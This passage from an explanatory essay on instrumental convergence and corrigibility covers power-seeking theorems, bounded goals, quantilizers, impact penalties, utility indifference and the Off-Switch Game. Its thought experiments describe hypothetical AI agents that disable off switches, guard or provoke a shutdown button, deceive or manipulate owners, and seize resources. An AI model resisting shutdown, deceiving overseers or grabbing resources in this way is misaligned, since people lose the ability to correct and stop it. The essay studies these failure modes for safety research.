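Here V* is the total discounted reward under the best policy from state s, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward of the agent's current state, because the agent cannot influence it. The fraction at the front turns the total into an amount per step. The formula gives 1/2 for shutdown and 2/3 for the right-hand room. The left-hand room falls between them, at about 0.61 when γ is 0.5, because the agent can be in one of its states only every other step. The average keeps rising with more options, so an agent that could settle in the best of nine states would average 9/10.

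The main results do not require the rewards to be random. If the numbers in any reward function are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles make it optimal to go right as to go left, and at least as many favour going left as favour shutdown. The proof pairs each shuffle that favours the left with one that favours the right, which is possible because the agent can do on the right whatever it can do on the left, with the states renamed. The agent also has some options on the right that have no match on the left.

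A guarantee of "at least half" is quite weak. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, raises it to at least three quarters for avoiding shutdown in this example, if the agent cares about its long-run average reward. The figure makes sense because shutdown is only one of four states where the agent can stay for good. The fraction can be much higher in environments with more options. The paper suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

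These theorems concern optimal policies, which real training may not find. Turner and colleagues leave extending the theory to learned policies for later work. They prove that keeping options open tends to be optimal, but they only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. The tendency to keep options open also depends on the agent valuing future rewards. If it values only immediate reward (γ = 0) and rewards are random and independent, going left and going right are equally likely to be best.

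Tarsney's version makes fewer assumptions about the agent's values and environment. His agents move through a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events, and may give the final outcomes any utilities between 0 and 1. He measures a position by the set of lotteries (lists of outcomes with their probabilities) it allows. He then draws a utility function at random, favouring no outcome in advance and ruling out only indifference between all outcomes.

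Tarsney proves that if one position allows every lottery that another does and some extra ones, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as a large sum of money roughly does, the agent chooses it with probability 1. The utilities in his model never exceed 1, so the results also cover goals with an upper limit. Such a limit can therefore make an agent refuse a gamble like Plan B without removing its interest in power.

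Clear comparisons of this kind are rare, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will prefer. For example, an agent facing ten possible outcomes might have to choose between two abilities. "Veto" lets it rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. "Boost" lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/4 and leaves the others at 1/12 each. An agent that would be happy with any outcome except one prefers the veto, which guarantees a good result, while the boost gives only an 11/12 chance. An agent that wants just one of the ten prefers the boost, which gives it a 1/4 chance instead of 1/9. Which ability confers more power therefore depends on what the agent wants. A paperclip maximiser resembles the second agent, because it values almost any world far less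 than a universe full of clips.

The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser would prefer anything else to it, and coming close is nearly as attractive. The thesis is therefore most informative about a machine with a good chance of controlling everything, as in Bostrom's story. It predicts much less about a machine with many rivals, for which pursuing power is risky and means giving up other things. Power in this sense need not hurt anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them proposed. Each has absolute power over the pizza without taking any from the others.

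### Objections from philosophers

Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also draws an agent's desires at random, but he finds less support for Bostrom. He finds that rational agents lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and keep more choices open for later, but he finds no general lean towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He also warns that some definitions make the thesis true but uninteresting. For example, if power means the ability to pursue one's ends without cost, it is useful by definition.

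Tarsney accepts that his simplest theorems are elementary, but he thinks they imply that if more power would certainly improve an agent's prospects, the agent will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. The theorems also cover the familiar examples of survival and free information. An agent that survives can usually still do nothing, so it keeps the lottery that death would have brought and gains others. Free information works in a similar way, because the agent can always ignore it.

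Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also reports Gallow's point that disempowering people might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. This is a good reply to the claim that agents with random goals would tend to disempower humanity. But it hardly applies to Bostrom's story, because a machine whose only goal is making paperclips would value interacting with people only as long as they helped it make more.

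Nate Sharadin's objection concerns the word "promote". Bostrom assumes that resources promote most goals, so he needs an account of what promoting a goal involves. Sharadin examines the leading accounts, including the idea that an action promotes a goal by making it more probable, and argues that none of them supports the dangerous kind of convergence. A defender can reply by dropping the word and, like Tarsney, describing agents that just compare the expected utilities of their options. This avoids the difficulty only for agents that are expected utility maximisers, so the argument then depends more heavily on a premise that was already in doubt.

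Rhys Southan and colleagues, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, challenge the claim that a rational agent will protect its own goal. Suppose that a paperclip maximiser gives up paperclips at noon on Monday and takes up stamp collecting. It pursues each goal for as long as it has it, so it's hard to say what it has done wrong. However, just before noon the agent still wants clips and can foresee that a stamp collector will make hardly any, so an agent that always picks the action with the most expected clips will keep its goal. Southan and colleagues may well be right that dropping a goal breaks no rule of practical reasoning, since people do it all the time. But Bostrom's machine is a maximiser by stipulation, so it would keep its goal anyway. Their objection matters more for machines that are rational in a looser sense. Tarsney's proofs do not help here, because he assumes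 that his agents are certain their utilities will not change.

Thorstad's own objection, the most general, is that people slide from "power would help with many goals" to "many agents will pursue power", and from there to "many agents will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity for good". He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), also by Thorstad, adds that destroying humanity would itself get in the way of many goals. For example, an agent that wants to cure patients has a strong reason to keep some people alive.

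This shows that we can learn little from the story about agents with several goals, but not that the story is incoherent, because Bostrom's machine has no scruples by definition. However, other goals don't always protect humanity. Suppose an agent counts the loss of humanity as −1 billion and each paperclip as +0.01. A million clips are worth only 10,000 to it, far too little to justify sacrificing humanity. But a trillion are worth 10 billion, ten times the loss. Thorstad recognises this possibility, which he calls "rapid swamping", and asks why anyone should expect developers to build such an agent. An agent slightly too fond of green tea would also have flawed goals, but it would normally be harmless. The paperclip agent is dangerous because the total value it assigns to paperclips can grow without limit, while the value it assigns to humanity is limited.

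Thorstad also challenges the theorems of Turner and colleagues. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave, where it does things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it offers more options than either room, so the theorems imply that most shuffles of any reward function favour going there. Defenders of the theorems could accept this, but then engineers could easily keep agents out of trouble. Defenders could instead object that a sensible agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another. Thorstad sympathises with this objection, but accepting it means giving up the assumption that every way of distributing rewards among the states is worth counting.

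The deeper disagreement is about how machines get their goals. Thorstad values helping an old woman across the street far above robbing her, and he doubts that he could easily have had those two values swapped. Neither upbringing nor training assigns values by shuffling them among outcomes. Yudkowsky uses his example of molecular shapes to express the opposite suspicion, that training can produce a goal with no recognisable connection to what developers wanted. No theorem about shuffled rewards can settle this, because the answer depends on what training does in practice. Tarsney does not claim that real machines' goals will look random, and notes that those goals could make machines disinclined to seek power.

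### The Riemann hypothesis after its proof

The problem Minsky gave his machine has since been solved. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked the result, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct.

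*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a letter in which Alpöge describes the work. Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods from a simpler setting and guided Claude to the right place to try it. Near the end, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. According to a *Quanta Magazine* report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the work took months of repeated effort under expert guidance.

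The proof shows that an AI could help settle the hypothesis without taking over the Earth's resources. Grey Enlightenment's blog post *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing he used. Even a very large share would have been one company's machines. The available computers were enough for this problem, contrary to what Minsky's story supposes.

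An attempt a few months earlier comes closer to Minsky's scenario. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had tried to resolve the Riemann hypothesis and failed. At that point Minsky's machine would look for more computers. Claude instead offered to write up a partial result it had found as a paper, and recommended that a human number theorist validate it.

Both episodes are evidence against the crude idea that any sufficiently capable machine will treat a hard problem as a reason to take over the world. Minsky said only that a program "might" do so. Neither episode tests what an expected utility maximiser would do, because nobody had given Claude the hypothesis as its only goal and an expert directed much of the successful work.

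Yudkowsky sees the proof as alarming for a different reason. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he says that over three decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis more often than any other challenge as an early warning of dangerously advanced AI. Only a week before, forecasters had still expected a solution around 2035. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. He compares the news to a private company announcing that it has enriched a million tons of uranium to 15 per cent, which is not weapons-grade but suggests that the process could go further. The proof bears on whether a machine could ever be powerful enough to carry out Plan B, but not on whether it would want to.

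## Limited goals that still do not end: the cauldron and the million paperclips

Capping the score removes the paperclip maximiser's reason to take risks to acquire the world's steel, but it does not guarantee that the machine will stop. An agent that scores one point for a full cauldron and nothing for a second can keep carrying water, because it can never be completely certain that the first one is full.

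### The broom as a program

In a talk that MIRI published as a transcript, Soares rewrote *Fantasia* to show how this could happen. Mickey gives the broom a program that scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The program predicts the average score for actions open to the broom and picks an action with a high score. Soares calls this last step "sorta-argmax" because a true argmax finds the best action, while a real program only has time to look at some of them. Yudkowsky had used the same cauldron and score a year earlier in a talk at Stanford, whose transcript is MIRI's *AI Alignment*.

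The broom's score omits nearly everything Mickey cares about besides a full cauldron. Soares suggests how a fuller version might begin: −10 if the workshop floods, −1,000,000 if someone gets killed, +0.2 if it's funny. Suppose some extra buckets raise the chance of a full cauldron from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent but flood the workshop. The broom's expected score rises by 0.0009, because its program doesn't count the flood. In the fuller version, the flood would subtract 10, over 11,000 times as much as the buckets add.

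Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that if a system optimises something that depends on only some of the variables it can affect, it will often push the others, which people may care about, to extreme values. *Edge instantiation* illustrates this with an AI that has to produce as many smiles as possible. The AI makes each smile as small as it can, because size is not part of the goal and small smiles leave room for more. The word "often" matters because the system pushes a variable only when that helps with the goal. The broom, for example, has no reason to repaint the workshop. Russell adds that this is essentially the old story of the sorcerer's apprentice or King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". That description fits Midas better than Goethe's apprentice, who did want the water he asked for.

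Adding the missing lines would not fix the program's other fault, which is that it maximises its expected score. It will make the cauldron as likely to be full as it can, even though the score looks modest, as Soares points out, because the broom can never get more than 1. If the probability is already 99.9 per cent and the program has resources to spare, it will use them to raise the probability further, because the cauldron might have a slow leak or "full" might mean slightly above the brim.

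A longer list can make this worse. If a death counts as −1,000,000, cutting the chance of a fatal accident by one in a million adds as much to the broom's expected score as filling the cauldron, so it might spend the night fencing off the well. According to MIRI's transcript of the Stanford talk, Peter Norvig made a similar point about Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. He observed that the lower-ranking laws would never matter, because there is always some tiny chance of harm to prevent.

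### What one more check is worth

Suppose the broom has done its ordinary work and its remaining doubt that the cauldron is full is 0.001. Each check halves the doubt. A check means looking into the cauldron and topping it up if the level is low, because looking alone would change the broom's estimate but not the amount of water.

The first check raises the expected score by 0.0005, the second by 0.00025, and each later one by half as much as the one before it. If checking carries no penalty, the broom never stops, even though all the checks together would raise the expected score by only 0.001.

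Because the total is so small, the checking ends if each check lowers the score even slightly, say by 0.0001, perhaps because the program counts the broom's time.

| Check | Doubt afterwards | Gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | +0.0004 |
| 2 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 | +0.00015 |
| 3 | 0.000125 | 0.000125 | +0.000025 |
| 4 | 0.0000625 | 0.0000625 | −0.0000375 |

The broom makes three checks and stops. If a check cost only a billionth of a point, it would still stop after 19.

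This works only if the penalty covers everything the owner cares about. Suppose the broom could divert a river through the workshop, which would remove almost all the doubt and take no longer than a single check. Diverting the river would gain almost 0.001 for a penalty of 0.0001, while three checks gain 0.000875 for a penalty of 0.0003. The broom would therefore choose the river, because the penalty counts its time but not the loss of Mickey's workshop.

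### Counting a million paperclips

Bostrom's example in *Superintelligence* is a machine whose final goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it still assigns a nonzero probability to having miscounted, or even to having hallucinated the whole job, so further work always has a higher expected utility than halting. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to the chapter, uses ten paperclips instead and gives Bostrom's term for the result, "infrastructure profusion", in which the AI turns most of the available resources into infrastructure for a goal that needed hardly any.

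Counting the same clips with the same camera for the hundredth time reveals very little about whether the camera works. To keep reducing its doubt, the machine needs more infrastructure, first new instruments and then more computers to look for mistakes in its own reasoning.

A goal may also need defending after it has been achieved. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everybody. A page from its online supplement, *Can the AI be satisfied*, imagines a superintelligence that cares only about painting a particular car red. It could spend energy making extra sure the car was red, and more energy on defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue.

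*Chaining the evil genie* defends limited goals. It argues that a machine with a paperclip factory and the goal of building exactly one paperclip has little reason to subjugate humanity, since it can just use the factory. If the machine is 99.9 per cent sure it will get its clip, conquering the world can raise that chance by at most 0.1 percentage points. If people would melt down the clip after a failed attempt, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 99.9 per cent. The maximiser with no ceiling, by contrast, would try to seize the world's steel for any chance of success better than one in a million.

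A ceiling therefore deters open conflict until the machine is overwhelmingly powerful. It does much less to prevent excess that nobody opposes, such as renting another thousand computers for a recount.

Mickey wanted what Soares, in *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, calls a "task", a goal with bounds on space, time, how much there is to achieve and how much effort it takes. Soares wants the same bounds on every routine inside the program, because a routine that minimises memory use, for example, could be open-ended even if the main goal is not. Researchers have proposed several ways to build in such bounds. (Soares also tries adding a suspend button, which raises the separate question of whether the broom would leave the button alone.)

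### Accepting a result that is good enough

The simplest proposal replaces "as probable as possible" with "probable enough". The economist Herbert Simon called this *satisficing*, which means taking an option that clears a threshold instead of searching for the best one. If the threshold is a 99 per cent probability that the cauldron is full, a few buckets are enough and the broom can stop.

However, diverting the river also meets the threshold, and a satisficer has no preference between the two plans. It picks whichever one its search finds first. A program that considers small, familiar actions first would use the buckets. But its safety then depends on the search order, which the designer has to preserve as the program gets better at thinking of plans.

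*Can we just make it lazy?*, another page from Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, raises the problem that a machine that does only enough to get a job done may find it just as easy to build a harder-working machine to do it, and the new machine need not stop. A very lazy person might likewise hand over all their work to a hard-working mind if they saw an easy way to create one. This is implausible for a cauldron, since carrying a few buckets is far less trouble than designing a mind. It is more plausible for a project like curing a disease, where any plan involves a great deal of delegated thinking. Even there, being able to build a maximiser is not a reason to build one. The danger is greatest if the limit on effort is a few lines of code, which the machine could very easily delete from a copy of itself.

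Yudkowsky and Soares also point out in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* that lazy people may still be hard to satisfy. They ask people who claim to have no vast ambitions whether they would let a reliable genie wipe out malaria. A more capable machine resembles someone with a genie, because it can change far more with the same effort. In the cauldron example, greater ability makes each check easier and brings the river within reach.

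Developers could train an AI on practice problems that penalise it for trying too hard. Yudkowsky and Soares predict this would produce only "a surface patch", which would not last once developers had made the AI capable enough to cure cancer. They think a planner that simply pushes towards its goal has a simpler and more stable structure than one that pushes a little and also avoids building anything that pushes harder. They doubt companies would even try, since persistent agents make more money. Their prediction about training may be right, but the appeal to simplicity does not establish it, because training favours simple planners only among those that score well, and a planner that goes too far will score badly if the trainers reliably notice.

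### Setting a deadline

A deadline works by making further effort useless once it has passed. If the goal is a full cauldron at noon, nothing the broom does after noon can change whether it succeeded. The broom may still be unsure, but checking is useful only while there is still time to add water.

Whether a limited goal ends can depend on how it is worded. Gallow describes a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. He argues that it has no need to hoard resources or make itself more intelligent, because that would only delay the milk. This is true until the machine has delivered the milk. If it then suspects that it went to the wrong house, it has a reason to keep investigating, because a late delivery is still better than none. If the goal were to deliver the milk within the next ten minutes, it would no longer have that reason once the ten minutes had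 passed.

A deadline does not limit what the machine does beforehand. Wiener's point about speed applies here, since a fast machine can do a great deal in ten minutes. The effects can also outlast the deadline, because if the broom has diverted the river by noon, the water keeps coming afterwards.

Many jobs, such as keeping a cauldron full all winter, have no natural deadline. Making the job repeat may help. A machine that has to make exactly ten million paperclips every year would endanger next year's output if it seized the Earth to recount this year's, because people might fight back and win. After thousands of recounts, even a small chance of losing that fight would exceed the chance of a miscount. This deterrent weakens as the machine gets stronger, and it works only if the machine's goal includes future years.

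### Charging for side effects

The penalty in the cauldron example covered only the broom's time. An *impact penalty* is meant to lower the score for every change to the world, without anyone having to list the changes. In the Stanford talk, Yudkowsky writes the new score as 1 − Impact if the cauldron is full and 0 − Impact if it is empty. A flood now lowers the broom's score even though nobody mentioned floods. But somebody still has to define impact and set its scale. If filling the cauldron counts as an impact of more than 1, the broom's best plan is to do nothing.

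Yudkowsky first tries counting how many parts of the machine's model of the world an action disturbs. This seems to work until the machine learns about gravity. A moving hand pulls on the Moon, accelerating it by roughly 10⁻³⁰ metres per second squared. Every action then disturbs practically everything and incurs the same penalty, so the penalty no longer affects the choice between actions. The next attempt measures how far each part moves:

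Impact(a) = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ(a) − xᵢ(∅)‖

Here xᵢ(a) is the state of part i of the world if the machine takes action a, and xᵢ(∅) is its state if the machine does nothing. The formula adds up the differences, and the Moon now adds very little to the total.

This measure penalises good effects as well as bad ones. A machine that cures someone's cancer could reduce its penalty by making sure the patient dies anyway, so that the death statistics stay the same. If the weather is so chaotic that any action will completely change it a year from now, the machine incurs that penalty whatever it does, so the penalty doesn't discourage it from rearranging the atmosphere to suit itself. The machine also has a reason to trick people into thinking it did nothing, because their beliefs are part of the world it is supposed to leave unchanged.

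A designer could exempt the intended result from the penalty. The cured patient's survival would then not be penalised, but the designer would have to decide whether the exemption also covered the patient's later career and children. Each such decision adds an entry to the list that the penalty was meant to replace.

### Aiming for a level

Living bodies mostly keep temperature, water and salt within a range rather than maximising anything, because too much is as bad as too little. Biologists call this *homeostasis*, and some researchers propose it as a pattern for AI goals. A machine with a target level loses points for overshooting, so it has a reason to stop pouring water once the cauldron is full.

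*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* examines whether this is enough. Its example is an AI that makes widgets. Conventional methods yield 10, efficient ones 15, dominating the world's widget industry 10,000, and rebuilding the universe 10⁶⁰. An AI that wants as many as possible prefers the last of these. An AI that wants 15 seems to have no reason to go beyond efficient methods. But suppose that its score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets, and that chance events disturb production. The expected score of a policy is then

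−var(v) − (E[v] − 15)²

where E[v] is average production and var(v), the variance, measures how widely production scatters around that average. Ordinary good work takes care of the second part. To improve the first, the AI has to suppress accidents. If production averages 15 with a variance of 4, the expected score is −4. If control of all its suppliers cut the variance to 0.01, the score would rise to −0.01. The target is perfectly normal, but a variance close to zero is not, and the AI may need an abnormal amount of control to get it.

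People who favour homeostatic goals reply that no organism has only one goal. Suppose the widget-maker has a second target, to control no other firms, which is also scored by the square of the error. Taking over three suppliers would then add 9 points to its penalty and remove fewer than 4. Because squaring the errors heavily penalises a large failure on any one target, the machine tends to spread its effort across all of them. They also question whether the machine needs to defend the result. A customer who orders a hundred paperclips expects to take them away, so a sensible target would not require the machine to guard the bin. Both replies depend on the designer choosing suitable targets. A widget-maker with no target for controlling other firms would still take over the suppliers. Researchers have begun to test whether language models keep to targets of this kind.

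The supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies gives another reason why limited goals may not make an AI stop. People want only so much oxygen, and scuba divers who have enough do not stockpile canisters. But most people would also keep improving the world if it were easy, and satisfying one desire does not remove another that has no limit. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one of them will never be fully satisfied.

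That inference is sound if the AI can keep pursuing its insatiable goal without interfering with its other goals. It does not follow that the AI would take everything. A person who always wants more music still stops playing the piano at midnight if they also want to stay on good terms with the neighbours. The outcome depends on whether the AI has goals that conflict with using up the Earth, and how much weight it gives them. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect it to have none that reliably protect people.

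### Choosing at random from the better actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a method that does not require a list of harms. The abstract printed in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of a maximiser that pursues stock market profits regardless of whether it causes a crash. Her alternative, a *quantilizer*, starts from ordinary actions, such as the trades that human traders make. It ranks them by expected score, keeps the best fraction q (the best tenth if q = 0.1), and picks one of those at random. At q = 1 it imitates the traders, and as q approaches 0 it approaches a maximiser limited to actions that traders sometimes take.

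Suppose that one in 10,000 ordinary ways of filling a cauldron floods the workshop, and that this one happens to score highest. A maximiser chooses it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps the best 1,000 and chooses the flood once in 1,000 attempts. This is ten times the ordinary rate, and it cannot be worse. If ordinary behaviour includes an action with probability D(a), the quantilizer chooses it with probability at most D(a)/q. Adding up over all actions gives

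expected harm ≤ (1/q) × ordinary expected harm

as long as no action counts as negative harm. The designer does not need to know which actions are harmful, or even what sort of harm to expect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it.

The same idea protects against faulty measurements, as *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) shows for agents that learn from numerical rewards. Suppose there are 100 rooms whose true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but one room's sensor is stuck at the maximum. An agent that chooses the room with the highest reading may stay there indefinitely. The paper's quantilising agent visits every room, then settles at random in one that reads above a threshold. With one broken sensor in a hundred, the paper's formula sets the threshold at 0.9. About ten rooms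 with working sensors pass, so the agent has roughly a one in eleven chance of settling in the room with the broken sensor.

The guarantee depends on how safe the ordinary behaviour is. *When to use quantilization* assumes that people may forget to mention some failures when they write down a goal, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. If traders regularly cause small crashes, a quantilizer may cause up to ten times as many. The starting collection also affects power-seeking. The theorems in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extend to quantilizers that treat every possible outcome as equally ordinary, and for most goals such quantilizers still tend to keep more outcomes open. A collection of real human actions is a much better place to start, because it would contain very few attempts to avoid shutdown by taking over a data centre.

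Ambitious work is harder to make safe in this way because it needs stronger selection. Choosing from the best tenth of plans takes only about 3.3 bits of selection. If only one ordinary plan in a trillion would cure a disease, q has to be about a trillionth, and the guarantee then allows harm up to a trillion times the ordinary level. *Embedded Agency* leaves open how to estimate the expected error or decide how much risk to accept.

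Quantilizing is harder to do safely over long tasks. An agent that quantilizes afresh at each step, with q = 0.1, can make a particular sequence of three actions 1,000 times as likely as usual, so it may choose an unusual and dangerous combination. Quantilizing over whole plans limits the increase to a factor of ten, but requires a collection of whole plans to choose from. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to step-by-step decisions and gives an efficient way to compute the policy. It does this by generalising a result for repeated games, which assumes that the hidden harms of different rounds are independent. That assumption suits mistakes that do their damage at once, like spilling a bucket, but is much less suited to a slow accumulation of power, where the harm comes from the combination of steps.

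### Giving an AI most of what it wants

*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a 2026 proposal from Redwood Research, argues that if an AI has unwanted goals that are easy to satisfy, developers could satisfy them as long as they do not catch the AI undermining their control. For example, an AI might want a high score from the program that grades its work. The paper compares this with hunger. Almost anyone would lie or steal if that were the only way to eat, so stable societies try to make sure that people can eat without doing so.

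Developers would find the right payment by running honest experiments to see what the AI accepts in place of a 99 per cent chance of the best cheap outcome it could get. Once the AI regularly receives that payment, it has little to gain by subverting its developers. If it is 90 per cent confident that they will keep paying, and wants nothing else, it should rebel only if its chance of success exceeds about 0.99 × 0.9, or 89 per cent. The developers could add a small bonus for good work, since an AI that already has nearly everything it wants might not try very hard.

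The proposal is not meant for AIs vastly more powerful than humanity, because they could be confident of winning. It can also backfire with weaker AIs. If 90 per cent of an AI's motivation is for cheap things and 10 per cent is for power, satisfying the desire for cheap things leaves the desire for power to drive its behaviour, although the AI would still risk losing its payments if anyone caught it seeking power.

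Finding out what an AI wants may be the hardest step. In a trial, Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of its own. In one of two runs, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for completing the task, and explained that doing something helpful seemed right in that conversation. In the other, it rejected both options. Developers can't reliably tell from either answer how much would keep it satisfied.

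## Whether a goal-driven device would let itself be switched off

Omohundro thought that his chess-playing robot would acquire resources and resist attempts to turn it off. Stuart Russell later made the same point about a robot that fetches coffee. Nobody has programmed it to value its life, but "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The philosopher Elliott Thornley quotes Russell's line in *The shutdown problem* (2024).

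Suppose the robot scores 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise. It succeeds 95 per cent of the time if nobody interferes, but there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way.

- Leave the switch alone: 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76
- Disable the switch first: 0.95

An expected utility maximiser will disable its off switch if doing so takes little effort. This is instrumental convergence applied to survival, and it requires a robot that knows about the switch and can interfere with it. Thornley contrasts such a robot with MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind. MuZero does not know that people could shut it down and cannot prevent them, so whether it stops depends only on them.

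The coffee robot has this motive because its score counts nothing but coffee. An obvious remedy is to include the switch in the score.

### Putting the button into the goal

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, tried this and found it surprisingly hard. They call an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite having reasons to resist. Thorstad lists their four requirements. A corrigible agent should

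- tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- not manipulate or deceive them;
- tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, that break;
- preserve their ability to correct it as it changes.

A broom that stops when Mickey presses its button meets the first requirement. It could still fail the others by telling him the cauldron is empty when it is full, ignoring a frayed wire in the button, or building a second broom with no button.

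In the MIRI talk that turned the broom into a program, Soares tries the simplest patch: the broom scores points for a full cauldron while the button is up, and for being suspended once it is down. The definition of "suspended" must leave no loophole, or the broom could technically shut itself down while a helper it had built kept filling the cauldron. Even with a perfect definition, the broom would have an incentive to influence whether the button is pressed.

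Suppose the broom has a 90 per cent chance of filling the cauldron, so carrying on is worth 0.9. If being suspended is worth 0.5, the broom does better if the button isn't pressed and has a reason to guard it. If being suspended is worth 1, the broom does better if the button is pressed, and it might flood the floor to make Mickey press it. Only a value of exactly 0.9 removes both motives, and that value stops working as soon as the broom finds a leak and its chance of success falls to 70 per cent.

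In *Shutdown seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose agents whose final goal is to shut down, and which do useful work as a means to that. If such an agent escaped and got control of its own off button, it would switch itself off, whereas a paperclip maximiser's escape would be disastrous. The main objection is that the agent might manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is "not so serious". It is less serious than resistance to shutdown, because shutting the agent down stops the manipulation, but any damage it had done to get its way would remain.

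The other approach is to keep the two values equal automatically. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI whose motives are uncertain and a guard ready to destroy it with a detonator. The guard is little protection against a very intelligent AI, which only has to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. Armstrong therefore asks what would happen if the AI did not care whether the detonator went off.

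For the broom, this means adding compensation to its score whenever somebody presses the button, so that it always expects the same score whether the button is up or down. Let P be the probability that somebody presses it, and V(a) the score the broom expects from action a if nobody does. The compensation raises the score after a press to V(a) as well, so

expected score of a = P × V(a) + (1 − P) × V(a) = V(a)

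P has disappeared, and the broom gains nothing by guarding the button or provoking Mickey into pressing it. But V(a) is also the score the broom would expect if the button could never be pressed, so it plans as though that were true. If repairing the frayed wire would lower V from 0.90 to 0.89, the broom leaves the wire alone. Soares points out that it would also approve an update that deleted the button's code as dead code, and that it might build helpers that ignored the button. Thornley adds that such an agent would make long-term investments even when it was almost certain to be shut down before they paid off.

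The indifferent broom therefore does not resist its owner, but it has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues concluded in 2015 that no proposal met all their requirements and that the problem remained "wide-open".

### A robot that is unsure what its owner wants

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, describes a robot that aims to do what its owner wants but is unsure what that is, so it can learn about the owner's wishes when the owner tries to switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its plan and wait for the owner to either let it proceed or switch it off.

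Suppose the robot thinks its plan is worth +10 to the owner with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the owner always judges correctly, they will allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad.

- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- Defer to the owner: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot leaves the switch alone because the owner will use it to stop a bad plan. No one has to reward or compensate the robot for being switched off.

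Now suppose the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. They allow the good plan with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Deferring is worth more than 2, the value of acting, only if the owner's chance of error, e, is below 0.4, which is also the robot's own chance of being wrong about the plan. More generally, if the robot puts the probability that the plan is good at p (at least one half), acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and deferring is worth 10(p − e), so deferring is better only if e is less than 1 − p. An owner who errs 5 per cent of the time can therefore rely on the robot to defer only if it is less than 95 per cent sure that the plan is good.

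| Robot's confidence in its plan | Act at once | Defer to owner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5.5 | Defers |
| 90% | 8 | 8.5 | Defers |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 | Acts |

If the robot's confidence is justified, the owner loses nothing by this, because a robot that is wrong 1 per cent of the time is a better judge than a person who is wrong 5 per cent of the time. The owner most needs the switch when the robot is 99 per cent confident but mistaken, and the robot then has a reason to bypass it. The robot also uses its own estimate of e, so it can disable the switch because it underestimates its owner.

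The philosopher Sven Neth gives two reasons for doubt in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). First, an AI agent may not value learning. The robot defers because it maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs in the standard way, and free information can never lower the expected utility of such an agent. Decision theorists have described other agents that would sometimes refuse free information, including some that give extra weight to bad outcomes. Second, even an agent that values learning may not be certain that it will learn what people prefer. Someone might press the switch because of a misunderstanding or on somebody else's orders.

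Both objections apply only to the guarantee. The arithmetic still suggests that uncertainty about the owner's wishes helps a great deal, as long as the robot is less sure of itself than of its owner. The harder problem is building a robot that wants whatever its owner wants, because that goal is no easier to instil than any other.

### Thornley's theorems

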